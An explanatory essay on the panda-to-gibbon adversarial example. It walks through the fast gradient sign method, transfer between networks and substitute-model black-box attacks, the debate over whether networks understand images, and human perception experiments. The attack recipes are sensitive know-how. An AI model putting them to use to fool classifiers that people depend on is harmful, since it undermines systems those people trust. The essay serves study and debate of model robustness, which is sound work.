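# The panda-to-gibbon image and the debate over whether neural networks understand what they see

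## How was a panda turned into a gibbon?

The panda-to-gibbon image is a row of three pictures from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015), a paper that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy of Google first posted in December 2014. The left picture is a photograph of a giant panda, the middle one is coloured static, and the right one is the same photograph with a very faint copy of the static added. The left and right pictures look the same to a person, but an image-recognition network labelled the left one "panda" and the right one "gibbon". The image has since become a standard example in the debate over whether neural networks understand what they see or only match patterns.

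### Image classifiers, confidence and gradients

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. It receives the picture as three numbers for each pixel, which give the brightness of red, green and blue. A neural network passes these numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple rule to the total, such as replacing a negative result with zero. An algorithm sets the weights during training. It compares the network's answers on labelled pictures with the correct labels, computes an error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

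The network that mistook the panda for a gibbon was GoogLeNet, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) described in *Going deeper with convolutions*. It has 22 layers with adjustable weights and takes pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, each with three colour values, for a total of 150,528 numbers. Its training pictures came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used in a yearly contest. The 2014 contest supplied about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, some as hard to tell apart as "Siberian husky" and "Eskimo dog". GoogLeNet won with seven versions working together on 144 croppings of each picture, which left the right label out of their top five guesses 6.67% of the time. A single version using one cropping did so 10.07% of the time.

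GoogLeNet's last step, called a softmax, converts 1,000 raw scores, one per label, into percentages that add up to 100%. Each percentage is the network's confidence in that label, and, as *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) explains, the label with the highest confidence becomes the answer. The network has no label for "none of these", so it gives an answer even for a picture of nothing.

For each pixel value, the gradient measures how much the network's error rises or falls when that value changes slightly. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes an attacker who starts with a picture of an airplane, uses the gradient to find which small changes raise the network's confidence in "cat", and then makes those changes to the picture.

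### Before the panda

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first reported that small changes to a picture's pixels can make deep networks misclassify it. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples, meaning inputs deliberately constructed to make a model give a wrong answer. They chose a wrong label for a picture, then used an optimisation program to search for the smallest perturbation (pattern of pixel changes) that would produce that label. Changes that a person can hardly see made AlexNet, the network that had won the 2012 ImageNet contest, apply the label "ostrich" to a random selection of pictures it had recognised correctly. They found an adversarial example for every picture they tried, in every network they studied.

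*Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, dates the first attacks of this kind to 2004, against simple spam filters. The 2013 paper added the discovery that deep networks, which were then breaking records in image recognition, had the same weakness. But the search was slow, and nobody knew why it worked. The panda paper, which shared two of its three authors with the 2013 paper, offered a fast method and an explanation.

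### The figure, panel by panel

GoogLeNet labeled the left-hand photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Some retellings get this number wrong. The blog post *When DNNs go wrong* (2017), for instance, gives it as 59.7%. By either figure, the network spread over 40% of its confidence across other labels before anyone altered the picture.

The middle panel shows the perturbation at full strength, where it looks like coloured noise. The network classified this noise on its own as "nematode", a kind of roundworm, with 8.2% confidence, which was low but still the highest among 1,000 labels. The noise is therefore not a hidden picture of a gibbon, and has its effect only in combination with this photograph, to which it is added at 0.007 times the strength shown.

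The right-hand panel, the sum, got the label "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

GoogLeNet ran the same fixed arithmetic on both pictures, and 99.3% is the share that the softmax assigned to "gibbon", one of 1,000 labels. Such shares are a poor guide to the chance of being right even on ordinary pictures, so 99.3% should not be read as near-certainty. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that modern networks' confidences do not represent true probabilities, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that most models were slightly overconfident on familiar kinds of data and more so as the data became less like their training data. The high score still makes the error more striking, because a low one might have warned a user that something was wrong.

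### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and his co-authors called their recipe the fast gradient sign method. In symbols, the perturbation η is

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the photograph as a list of numbers, y is its correct label ("panda"), θ stands for all the network's weights, and J is the error, which is large when the network gives the correct label little confidence. The symbol ∇ₓ means "the gradient with respect to x". Making the gibbon takes four steps:

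1. Run the photograph through the network and compute the error J for the label "panda".
2. Work backwards through the layers to get the gradient, one number for each of the 150,528 pixel values. Training uses the same procedure to find out how to change the weights; here the weights stay fixed and the picture changes.
3. Keep only the sign of each number: +1 if raising that pixel value would raise the error, −1 if lowering it would.
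4. Multiply these signs by ε (epsilon), the largest change allowed to any single pixel value, and add the result to the photograph.

Step 3 discards the sizes because ε limits how far each value may move. If the error responds roughly in proportion to the change in each value, then moving every value by the full ε in its harmful direction does the most damage, since even a pixel that matters very little adds to the error. The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas the 2013 method needed a long search for each picture.

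For the panda, ε was 0.007 on the scale GoogLeNet uses internally. An ordinary digital picture stores each colour value in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels. According to the figure's caption, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest bit of that encoding after conversion to GoogLeNet's scale. (This would fit a scale from −1 to 1, where one level is about 0.0078.) So no colour value in the panda changed by more than roughly the smallest step a normal image file can record.

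The formula does not specify "gibbon". The 2013 researchers chose "ostrich" in advance, but this method only pushes the picture away from "panda", and the new label is whichever one that change happens to produce. The figure is therefore not evidence that GoogLeNet treated pandas and gibbons as especially similar.

### Why so small a change is enough

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks can be fooled because they are too simple and behave too much like plain weighted sums. Researchers had at first suspected that the networks were too complicated, and that their highly nonlinear response to the input left pockets of error close to every picture.

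A single unit in a neural network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, every product rises, and the total rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of inputs. The total effect therefore grows in proportion to the number of pixels, even though each pixel still changes by only ε.

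An illustration with GoogLeNet's input size shows the scale of this. The weights are invented, and a real network has many layers, not one sum. Let there be 150,528 inputs, with weights of typical size 0.01, and let ε be 0.007. Changes that all line up with the weights add

0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 10.5

to the total. Now let each input move by the same 0.007, but up or down at random. Most of the changes cancel, and the typical result grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

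0.007 × 0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 0.03

Suppose this total is the raw score for "gibbon". Softmax exponentiates the scores, so a rise of 10.5 multiplies that label's probability by more than 30,000 relative to any label whose score has not changed. A rise of 0.03 multiplies it by about 1.03. The two perturbations are equally faint and would look like the same kind of static to a person, but only the one computed from the gradient raises the score enough to matter. An attacker therefore has to calculate the pattern, and the ordinary graininess of photographs does not turn pandas into gibbons.

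Experiments on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, also show that calculated changes mislead networks more than random ones. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that calculated changes averaging about 0.06, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, made a small network misread every digit. Random noise of size 1 made the digits barely readable to people, yet 51% of them were still classified correctly.

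The panda is a single example, but the 2015 paper also reports error rates on smaller images. The clearest case is a one-layer model that tells 3s from 7s. Because this model is a weighted sum, the fast gradient sign method finds the exact worst case rather than an approximation. With ε at 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. On all ten digits, at the same ε, a shallow softmax classifier got 99.9% wrong. A maxout network, a deeper design that misreads only about 1% of unaltered digits, got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the whole brightness range and is plainly visible, unlike the change to the panda. The relevant comparison is with people, who can still read the altered digits easily.

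The paper's main evidence for the linear account is that a method designed for weighted sums also fools deep networks. The researchers also moved a digit steadily further along the gradient's signs. The maxout network's raw scores changed in nearly straight lines, and its answers stayed wrong over a wide range of ε, so the errors were not confined to small pockets. They then tested a radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point. It misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial digits, but its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%, against 60.6% on unaltered digits. Networks of that kind generalise poorly, and the researchers' attempts to train deeper ones that resisted perturbation failed. In their view, designers had chosen near-linear parts because these are easy to train, and that choice made the networks vulnerable.

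Other kinds of machine learning models can be fooled in the same way. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* reports successful attacks on every type of model tested, including simple older methods such as nearest neighbour, which gives an input the label of its closest match in the training data.

The linear account explains well how many tiny changes can add up, but it explains less about why the network learns the weights it does. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes a later account in which the weights reflect real, predictive patterns that people do not notice.

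### Transfer

An adversarial example made for one model often fools others, a tendency known as transfer. To measure it, Szegedy and his co-authors in 2013 split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Perturbations just strong enough to fool the first network on every test digit made the second misread 5.9%, only slightly more than the 2.4% it misread with random noise of similar size. When they strengthened the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1, the second network misread 43%, compared with under 3% for noise of that strength. The two halves had no images in common, so the shared weakness could not come from particular training images. A network of a different design, trained on the same half as the first, misread 98% of the strengthened examples.

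On the linear account, a perturbation works because of its direction. If models trained on the same task also arrive at similar weights, a perturbation that harms one should harm another. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by giving a shallow softmax classifier examples made for a deep maxout network. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with about 11% expected from guessing among the nine wrong digits. A radial basis function network, the least linear of the three models, agreed with the maxout network in 54.3% of such cases. Goodfellow and colleagues accepted that linearity could not explain every shared mistake. Combining models did not help much either. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks still got 87.9% of digits wrong when the perturbation targeted only one of them.

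Because adversarial examples transfer between networks, an attacker can also fool a network without having the weights needed to compute its gradient. OpenAI described how an attacker can train a substitute model on the labels the target gives to chosen inputs, compute adversarial examples for the substitute, and use them on the target, often successfully. The 2015 paper does not report whether the panda image fooled any network besides GoogLeNet, but the digit experiments suggest that the effect is not peculiar to one network.

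## Why did critics take it as evidence that networks do not understand?

In the panda paper, Goodfellow and colleagues discussed the 2013 discovery of adversarial examples and wrote that image classifiers, even those with excellent test scores, are "not learning the true underlying concepts" that determine the right label. They compared such a classifier to a Potemkin village, a row of painted house-fronts with nothing behind them, because it works on naturally occurring pictures but fails on ones that almost never occur.

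Goodfellow and his co-authors called criticism of deep networks in particular "somewhat misguided". One-layer models have the same weakness, as the test on 3s and 7s showed. Deep networks also have an advantage, because a large enough one can keep its output constant around each training picture and still give different pictures different labels, which a weighted sum cannot do. A theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them, and ordinary training does not reward resistance to perturbation. The co-authors therefore thought researchers might be able to fix the flaw. Their defence does not answer the charge about concepts, however. Few people would say that a one-layer model understands digits, so its failing in the same way is not evidence that a deep network understands them.

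### Chollet, Marcus and their examples

In *The limitations of deep learning* (2017), François Chollet of Google, who created the Keras software library for neural networks, described adding a "gibbon" gradient to a picture of a panda. His version aims directly at the label "gibbon", unlike the original method. He took the result as evidence that networks are brittle and that they label images in a way deeply different from human perception.

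He concluded that deep learning models do not understand their input, "at least not in any human sense". He argued that people's understanding of images, sounds and language grows out of their experience of moving and sensing with a body. A network has only its training examples, and learns the much narrower task of matching inputs to labels. People overlook this because they readily see minds in things, as when a smiley face drawn on a rock makes the rock look happy.

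Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, reached a similar verdict from examples that did not include the panda. His paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) listed networks that had mistaken yellow and black stripes for a school bus, a parking sign covered in stickers for a well-stocked refrigerator, lightly defaced stop signs for speed limit signs, and a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle. He wrote that no healthy person would make the mistake about the turtle or the parking sign. *Rebooting AI* (Marcus and Davis, 2019) added a foam-covered baseball labelled "espresso", a banana labelled "toaster" after someone put a sticker beside it, and an unusually positioned school bus labelled "snowplow".

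These examples are of different kinds. The stripes are a fooling image, which looks abstract to people but which a model labels confidently. The turtle and the stop signs are real objects that researchers altered on purpose. The parking sign and the snowplow are mistakes about scenes with no added pattern. The banana is probably the weakest example, because the sticker looks like a psychedelic toaster, and "toaster" is a somewhat reasonable answer when a network must give one label to a picture showing both.

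Marcus said in Scientific American's *How to Hack an Intelligent Machine* (2018) that "the machine doesn't understand the scene as a whole". He said it can recognise an object without understanding what the object is for, what causes what, or who is doing what to whom. The article illustrates this with a network that can name a dog's breed from a new photograph but cannot recognise that the person should be walking the dog and not the other way round.

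### The argument in steps

Neither critic set out his reasoning formally. With the panda as the example, it runs roughly like this:

1. A change too faint for people to notice switched the network's answer from "panda" to "gibbon".
2. A system that understood what a panda is would not switch its answer because of so faint a change.
3. Therefore the network does not understand what a panda is.

The experiment shows that the network changed its answer, so the dispute is about whether a system that understood the image would have kept it. It is easier to defend a weaker claim, such as that a reliable system would have kept its answer, or that a system that sees as people do would have. These claims support different conclusions, and critics often moved between them without saying so.

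### Unreliability

One can call the network unreliable without a theory of understanding, and Goodfellow and colleagues gave an engineering reason for doing so. Cameras and image files record brightness only to a limited precision, so a classifier should ignore changes smaller than that precision. A perturbation of about that size changed GoogLeNet's classification.

The panda image shows only that a network is unreliable when someone is trying to fool it, though, because somebody has to calculate the perturbation. Other cases involve no such calculation. Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room* (2018) describes an experiment in which Amir Rosenfeld, Richard Zemel and John Tsotsos inserted an elephant into a picture of a living room. A network that had correctly identified the furniture then called a chair a couch and in some trials missed a row of books, even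 when the elephant was far from them. It sometimes labelled the elephant a sheep and sometimes missed it.

Marcus argued that networks do well on inputs close to their training examples and fail on those further away, and he regarded their vulnerability to fooling as an extension of this problem. In 1997 he had trained small networks to return whatever number he gave them, using only even numbers written in binary. They returned some new even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one, returning 14, for example, when given 15.

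That explanation fits the elephant and the oddly positioned bus but not the panda, because the altered picture is almost identical to a photograph that GoogLeNet labelled correctly. Marcus could reply that the picture is unusual in a different sense, since natural photographs almost never contain noise that lines up with a network's gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested something similar when they placed adversarial examples among low-probability images. But this reply gives a different explanation for the failure. The network failed on an ordinary panda rather than on an unfamiliar kind of object, such as the elephant on the living-room floor. Training on more, or more varied, ordinary photographs might well help with buses, but it would not obviously help with the panda.

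### Perception unlike ours

People and GoogLeNet gave different answers to the altered panda, but that alone doesn't show that they process pictures differently. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrowed a distinction from linguistics and child psychology. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does in a given situation. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. This suggests that they do know, and that their clumsiness hides it. In other cases, there really is a difference in competence. Chimpanzees don't have the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

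Firestone asked for the same care when comparing people with machines. A network receives the exact numbers in an image, while a person sees the image on a screen, through an eye that blurs fine detail. Some perturbations are too small to change even one bit on an ordinary display, so they never reach the person. This is a serious objection to the usual reading of the panda, whose perturbation was about the size of the smallest bit. People may fail to notice it because of the limits of their eyes and screens. Only experiments on people can settle what their brains would do with the pattern if they could see it.

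Firestone's other main point, about labels, applies less well to the panda. A person who sees stripes can answer "stripes", while a classifier has to pick from a fixed list and may choose "school bus" as the closest match. That is a good defence for many fooling images, but "panda" was on GoogLeNet's list, and the network had chosen it for the unaltered photograph. Firestone also remarks that one person might call Michelangelo's *David* a man and another might call it marble, with each ready to give the other's answer second. GoogLeNet's lower-ranked answers don't fit that pattern, because after the perturbation "panda" and the other 998 remaining labels shared 0.7% of the network's confidence.

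Firestone thought there was probably a deep gap between people and networks in judging whether two abstract shapes are the same or different. People find this trivial, but when researchers trained nine convolutional networks, the standard type for images at the time, to do it, all nine stayed at or near chance. Poor human eyesight can't explain the gap because people did better, and the list of labels can't explain it because there were only two possible answers. The result is therefore better evidence than the panda that those networks saw differently from people.

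Researchers can also make the comparison in the other direction, by testing networks on visual illusions that fool people. When Firestone wrote, such studies had given mixed results. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) tested recent models that take both images and text, using ten types of illusion on which an earlier study had recorded the quick choices of 256 people. The models were good at estimating which images mislead people, and their estimates correlated with human errors at 0.66 to 0.76. But the illusions rarely fooled the models themselves, and their own answers correlated with human errors at only 0.10 to 0.30. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the only one of 11 open models to pass the control images, was an exception on the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make equal lines look unequal. It showed the illusion at almost exactly human strength.

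So most of these models seem to differ from people, though their answers may not measure vision alone. When the researchers prompted Google's Gemini to answer as a young adult, the strength of its illusions rose from 20% to 84% of the human level. They attributed the rise to what the model had learned about human errors, since the picture had not changed.

### No understanding at all

Human visual illusions are also a problem for the critics' strongest conclusion, that networks do not understand what they see. The two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to people who have just measured them and found them equal, yet nobody concludes that those people do not understand length. A viewer can therefore respond wrongly to a contrived picture and still understand what is in it.

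Critics can fairly answer that the panda is a worse mistake than a visual illusion, because the network's answer changed to a different animal. People who suspect an illusion can also measure it with a ruler and correct their judgment. Tsotsos told Quanta Magazine that human vision can go back to look for where it went wrong, whereas in most networks of the time information flowed only one way, from pixels to answer. GoogLeNet had no way to recheck "gibbon". This seems to me the best form of the critics' case, but it rests on how GoogLeNet was built, which one could discover without an adversarial example.

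Firestone adds that whether a machine processes pictures as people do is a separate question from whether it is intelligent or has a mind. An animal with very different eyes from ours may still tell its food from its enemies.

Whether the panda image supports the critics depends largely on what understanding requires. Chollet argued in 2017 that it requires bodily experience. If he was right, GoogLeNet would have lacked understanding even if it had resisted every perturbation, so the image adds nothing to his argument. Marcus thought understanding requires a grasp of causes, purposes and who is doing what to whom. GoogLeNet was trained to give each picture one label, and neither "panda" nor "gibbon" is much evidence either way of whether it had that kind of knowledge.

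The panda image is most relevant to the standard that Goodfellow and colleagues used, which is whether the network had learned what makes something a panda. The ears, the fur and the black eye patches were all still in the picture when the network's label changed. This is good evidence that the label did not depend on those features alone, but the network may still have used them in combination with other patterns that the perturbation reversed. On Buckner's account, those other patterns can be real and predictive too.

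### Current systems

Small changes to an image still mislead neural networks. Researchers at the University of Iowa (2026) altered a photograph of a giant panda so that a model labelled it "bubble", and offered mathematical evidence that deep networks are inherently fragile when each input consists of very many numbers. Communications of the ACM's *When Images Fool AI Models* reports that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also misinterpret altered images that would not confuse people. Neither result shows how often the leading models of late 2026 fail.

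*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides better figures for mistakes on unperturbed pictures. The researchers gave 18 models 544 simple questions, some about text and some about images. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required a correct answer on every repeated try and close variant of a question, the average fell to 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text. The test included only questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, so these are not error rates for everyday use.

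*HumanSightBench* (2026) found similarly uneven performance. Before it added GPT-6-Astra, a newer OpenAI model, all eight models tested had failed the same 16% of its 2,876 items in all three runs. GPT-6-Astra ranked first outright in 11 of 21 visual abilities but trailed another model on colour perception.

These errors only partly match Marcus's diagnosis that machines recognise objects but do not grasp the scene. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed attempts at intuitive visual tasks by cause. Perception errors accounted for 53%, and another 41% were failures to infer what a picture implies without showing, which is close to the weakness Marcus described. Abstract reasoning accounted for only 5%. The models also often failed at the recognition he had credited them with, misidentifying an object, a person or a role in 20% of failures.

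Marcus still holds his view as firmly. In *New Ways to Corrupt LLMs*, Marcus (2025) described language models as "statistics without comprehension". In one of his examples, a model told that a man likes yellow becomes more likely to guess that he drives a school bus. He turned to vision in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models* (March 2026), citing *MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026). *MIRAGE* found that leading models readily describe images that nobody has given them, and that one model ranked first on a chest X-ray test without access to any X-rays. These findings are a strong reason to distrust such tests as measures of sight, but weaker evidence about what a model does when it has the X-ray.

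Chollet's position has shifted more. In his 2017 essay, he also claimed that no deep learning model could read a description of a software product and produce the code, however much data it trained on. Language models now routinely write working programs from plain descriptions. He based his prediction on the premise that a network is only a chain of smooth geometric transformations, and he used the same premise to argue that networks do not understand. The failed prediction makes the premise less reliable for predicting what networks cannot do, though it does not refute his view of understanding.

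The 2025 edition of Chollet's textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, keeps the panda passage almost word for word and extends the point to language models, whose answers can get worse when someone changes only the names in a question. The corresponding passage about programs now uses the addition of long numbers as its example. Chollet writes there that larger models have made no progress on the problems he raised in 2017, because they are still curves fitted to data.

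Chollet makes an exception for systems that search or learn while working on a problem. Each of his ARC-AGI puzzles gives a few examples of an unfamiliar rule for transforming a grid, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. Ordinary language models had reached only about 10%, but OpenAI's o3, previewed in December 2024, scored 76%, and 88% with far more computing. Chollet credited o3 with "signs of genuine fluid intelligence", while noting its enormous cost and its failures on some puzzles that people find easy. He judged it by its ability to handle new problems rather than by whether a faint pattern could still make it mistake a panda for a gibbon.

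## Are people fooled by the same images?

The critics' argument assumes that a pattern like the panda's has no effect on people. The altered picture still looks like a panda, but that is weak evidence, both because of Firestone's point about screens and eyes and because a pattern could influence someone's judgment without changing their answer. Researchers have therefore shown people stronger patterns and given them tasks that can detect a small influence. People lean slightly towards the network's mistake, though far less than networks do.

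### Brief glimpses

An attacker cannot compute a gradient for a human brain, so Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, relied on transfer, in which a perturbation built to fool one system also fools another. The team, which included Ian Goodfellow of the panda paper, built perturbations to fool ten networks at once, because a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to transfer. They placed a layer in front of each network to imitate the retina, blurring the picture more towards its edges. This kept the perturbations from depending on detail that the eye would lose.

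They also used much stronger perturbations, with an ε of 32 on the 0–255 scale of ordinary image files, compared with about 1 for the panda. People could see the perturbations on the screen, but the animal was still recognisable.

The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions. Ten high-contrast random patterns followed immediately to cut short further processing of the picture. Participants then had to choose between dog and cat, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage, depending on the session. At this speed people make mistakes even on unaltered pictures, so a small effect from altering a picture shows up in their error rate. The short exposure also leaves the brain little time to send signals back from later stages of vision to earlier ones, which the ten networks could not do at all.

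Any noise makes a picture harder to recognise, so a drop in accuracy alone would not prove much. As a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to its picture. The flipped pattern has the same strength and texture but no longer lines up with the picture. On two networks not used to make the perturbations, the upright versions succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed the answer for at most 1.5% of pictures.

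Most participants did worse with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one: 22 of 35 with cats and dogs, 16 of 24 with spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 with vegetables. About half would have done so by chance. The average difference was clear for cats and dogs and for vegetables, and borderline for spiders and snakes.

With only two buttons, however, a participant who misidentified a dog had to answer "cat", so these results cannot show whether the perturbation made the dog look like a cat or just less like a dog. The researchers therefore added a "false" condition, in which both answers were wrong. They perturbed a photograph of something else, such as an airplane, towards "dog" or "cat" with ε at 40, and made the participant choose between those two labels. If the perturbation only degraded the image, participants would have no reason to prefer either label. In all three groups,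 participants chose the label the perturbation was aimed at significantly more than half the time. The bias was significant in their quick answers but not in their slow ones.

Elsayed and colleagues reported that people with unlimited time were generally not fooled. This mattered because if unhurried viewers had also seen a cat, one could argue that the picture now showed a cat and nobody had made a mistake. The researchers suggested two explanations for why time makes a difference. Signals sent back through the visual system may let people correct the error, which is close to Tsotsos's point about looking again. Or unhurried people may have weaknesses of their own that perturbations built on one-way networks do not exploit. The researchers could not tell from the experiment which explanation was right.

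### Unlimited time

Several of the same researchers returned to the question in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). The paper's first experiment is the 2018 one, with the same 38 participants, so it is not a replication. In the 2023 analysis, participants made errors 4 to 9 percentage points more often than with the flipped control.

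They also found a problem with that control. In a new version of the cat-and-dog task without a time limit, people made errors on 13.5% of pictures with upright perturbations and 8.9% with flipped ones. A perturbation built for a particular photograph may cover the details that distinguish a cat from a dog, and the flipped version would miss them. The researchers accepted that this could account for some of the 2018 effect. This matters less in the "false" condition, where the picture contained no cat or dog to obscure.

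In their new experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues distinguished between the dominant signal in a perturbed picture, which is the subject of the original photograph, and the subordinate signal, which is the perturbation. A network's answer follows the subordinate signal, while people's answers follow the dominant one so strongly that any influence of the perturbation is hidden. To reveal that influence, the researchers showed participants two versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit, and asked a question that the photograph's subject could not settle, such as which version looked more like a cat.

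About 390 people took part in each of three such experiments, with ε set at 2, 4, 8 or 16 on the 0–255 scale:

- In Experiment 2, both pictures showed a cat, say. One perturbation raised the networks' score for "cat" and the other lowered it.
- In Experiment 3, both pictures showed something else. One had a perturbation towards "cat", and the other had the same perturbation mirrored left to right.
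- In Experiment 4, both pictures again showed something else, such as an omelette. One had a perturbation towards "cat" and the other towards a different label, such as "truck".

People chose the picture the networks favoured on roughly 53% to 55% of trials in Experiment 2 and 55% to 57% in the other two experiments, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. The bias grew with ε but was detectable even at ε = 2.

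Experiment 4 is the most convincing of the three, although its question is the oddest. In Experiment 2, people might have chosen the sharper picture, and in Experiment 3 the more distorted one, though a further check gave evidence against that. In Experiment 4, people were asked two different questions about the same pair of pictures, and their choices shifted with the question, which a general preference for one picture's quality would not explain.

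The effect is still small. In Experiment 4, with ε at 2, people's choices matched the perturbation on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that had not been used to make it. Of these experiments, this one came closest to the panda, but its perturbation was still about twice as strong. Participants never saw the panda itself. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify a single perturbed picture, people made few errors even with ε at 16. People and networks therefore share some sensitivity to these patterns, but nothing here suggests that a person would call the panda a gibbon.

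The researchers attributed the sensitivity that people and networks share to subtle statistical regularities in natural images. They doubted that it arose because the networks are wired like the brain. Perturbations from convolutional networks, whose design borrows from the visual cortex, swayed people, but so did those from self-attention networks, which directly relate distant parts of a picture and have no such origin. When people compared pictures from the two kinds of network, they more often picked the self-attention network's as closer to the target. Its perturbations contained more edges, which people tended to prefer.

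This makes it harder to argue that the patterns that mislead networks are meaningless to people. But critics can fairly reply that what matters is whether the photograph or the pattern determines the answer, and for people it was nearly always the photograph.

### Guessing the machine's label

Fooling images have no recognisable subject to compete with the pattern, so agreement between people and networks might be easier to find. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told people about a machine that sometimes gives surprising answers and asked them to guess its answer for each picture. They ran eight experiments with 1,800 people, using images that other researchers had made to mislead networks without using a model of the eye.

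In the first experiment, participants saw 48 fooling images and chose between the network's label and a random one. They picked the network's label 74% of the time. When participants could choose from all 48 labels, 88% of them still agreed with the network more often than chance. The figure was 90% in a version that asked "What is this?" without mentioning a machine.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed these results and pointed out that participants could count as "above chance" while agreeing with the network on very few pictures. Someone guessing among 48 labels for 48 pictures would match the network once on average, so two matches put a participant above chance. Half of the participants with exactly one match were also counted. By this method, about 45% of people guessing at random would appear to agree with the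 network. The average participant in the 48-label tasks matched it on only about 10% of pictures, or five out of 48, where chance was 2%. None of the 335 participants matched it on half of the pictures.

The gap between the two measures varies from task to task:

| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, two labels | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
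| Fooling images, 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Static-like fooling images, choice of eight | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Perturbed digits, nine labels | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small perturbed patch, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Perturbed 3D objects, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

Both sets of figures are correct, because nearly everyone agreed with the network, but almost always only a little. A few pictures also contributed far more to the agreement than the rest. One labelled "chainlink fence" looks like one, while agreement on 21 of the 48 pictures was at or below chance.

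Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether people had been matching on colour and rough shape. One fooling image contains a glowing orange curve, which the network called a volcano. "Volcano" is an easy guess among random labels, so the researchers offered it alongside "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which could also explain an orange glow. Across ten such images, agreement fell from 49.8% with random labels to 28.5% with competing ones, where chance was 25%. The network had been over 99% confident with 999 alternatives. The researchers picked the competing labels by eye to make the task hard, so 28.5% is not a general measure of agreement, but the drop shows how much the earlier results depended on the choices offered. In another test, with static-like images the researchers had generated, agreement was at chance.

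Zhou and Firestone had themselves distinguished between looking like something and looking to be it. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for a dog. A classifier can't express this difference, and the participants couldn't either. On this reading, people and networks may respond to some of the same features, even though people would never mistake the picture for a volcano.

The 3D objects included turtles and baseballs with misleading textures, so they are relevant to Marcus's examples. People chose the network's label over a random one slightly more often than not. This result is compatible with Marcus's remark about the turtle, because people were guessing which of two labels a machine had given.

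None of this applies directly to the panda. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could see a gibbon in it "even under forced-choice conditions", citing the limits of eyes and screens, as Firestone did again in 2020. Dujmović and colleagues replied that eyesight cannot be the main difference between people and networks in general, because networks also fail when an object's colour or pose changes, and people see those changes perfectly well and ignore them.

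### Perturbations from robust models

The perturbations discussed so far came mostly from ordinary networks. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared these with perturbations from robust models, which keep most of their accuracy under small perturbations because they are trained on perturbed pictures. The 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then chose among nine labels, such as "dog", "frog" and "crab".

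The researchers limited the total size of a perturbation but let the change vary from pixel to pixel. To measure the size, they squared the change to each colour value, which runs from 0 to 1, added the squares and took the square root. The limit was 30. Spread evenly, a perturbation of that size would change every value by about 20 steps out of 255, far more than in the panda image. Random noise of this size does not stop people from recognising a picture, and two unrelated ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart by the same measure.

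Perturbations from an ordinary network barely affected people, even at full size. With perturbations from a robust model, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original subject. When the researchers aimed for a particular label, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often people failed to name the original subject, so brief viewing does not explain the result. Disrupting people's answers still typically took about twice as large a perturbation as disrupting those of a second robust model.

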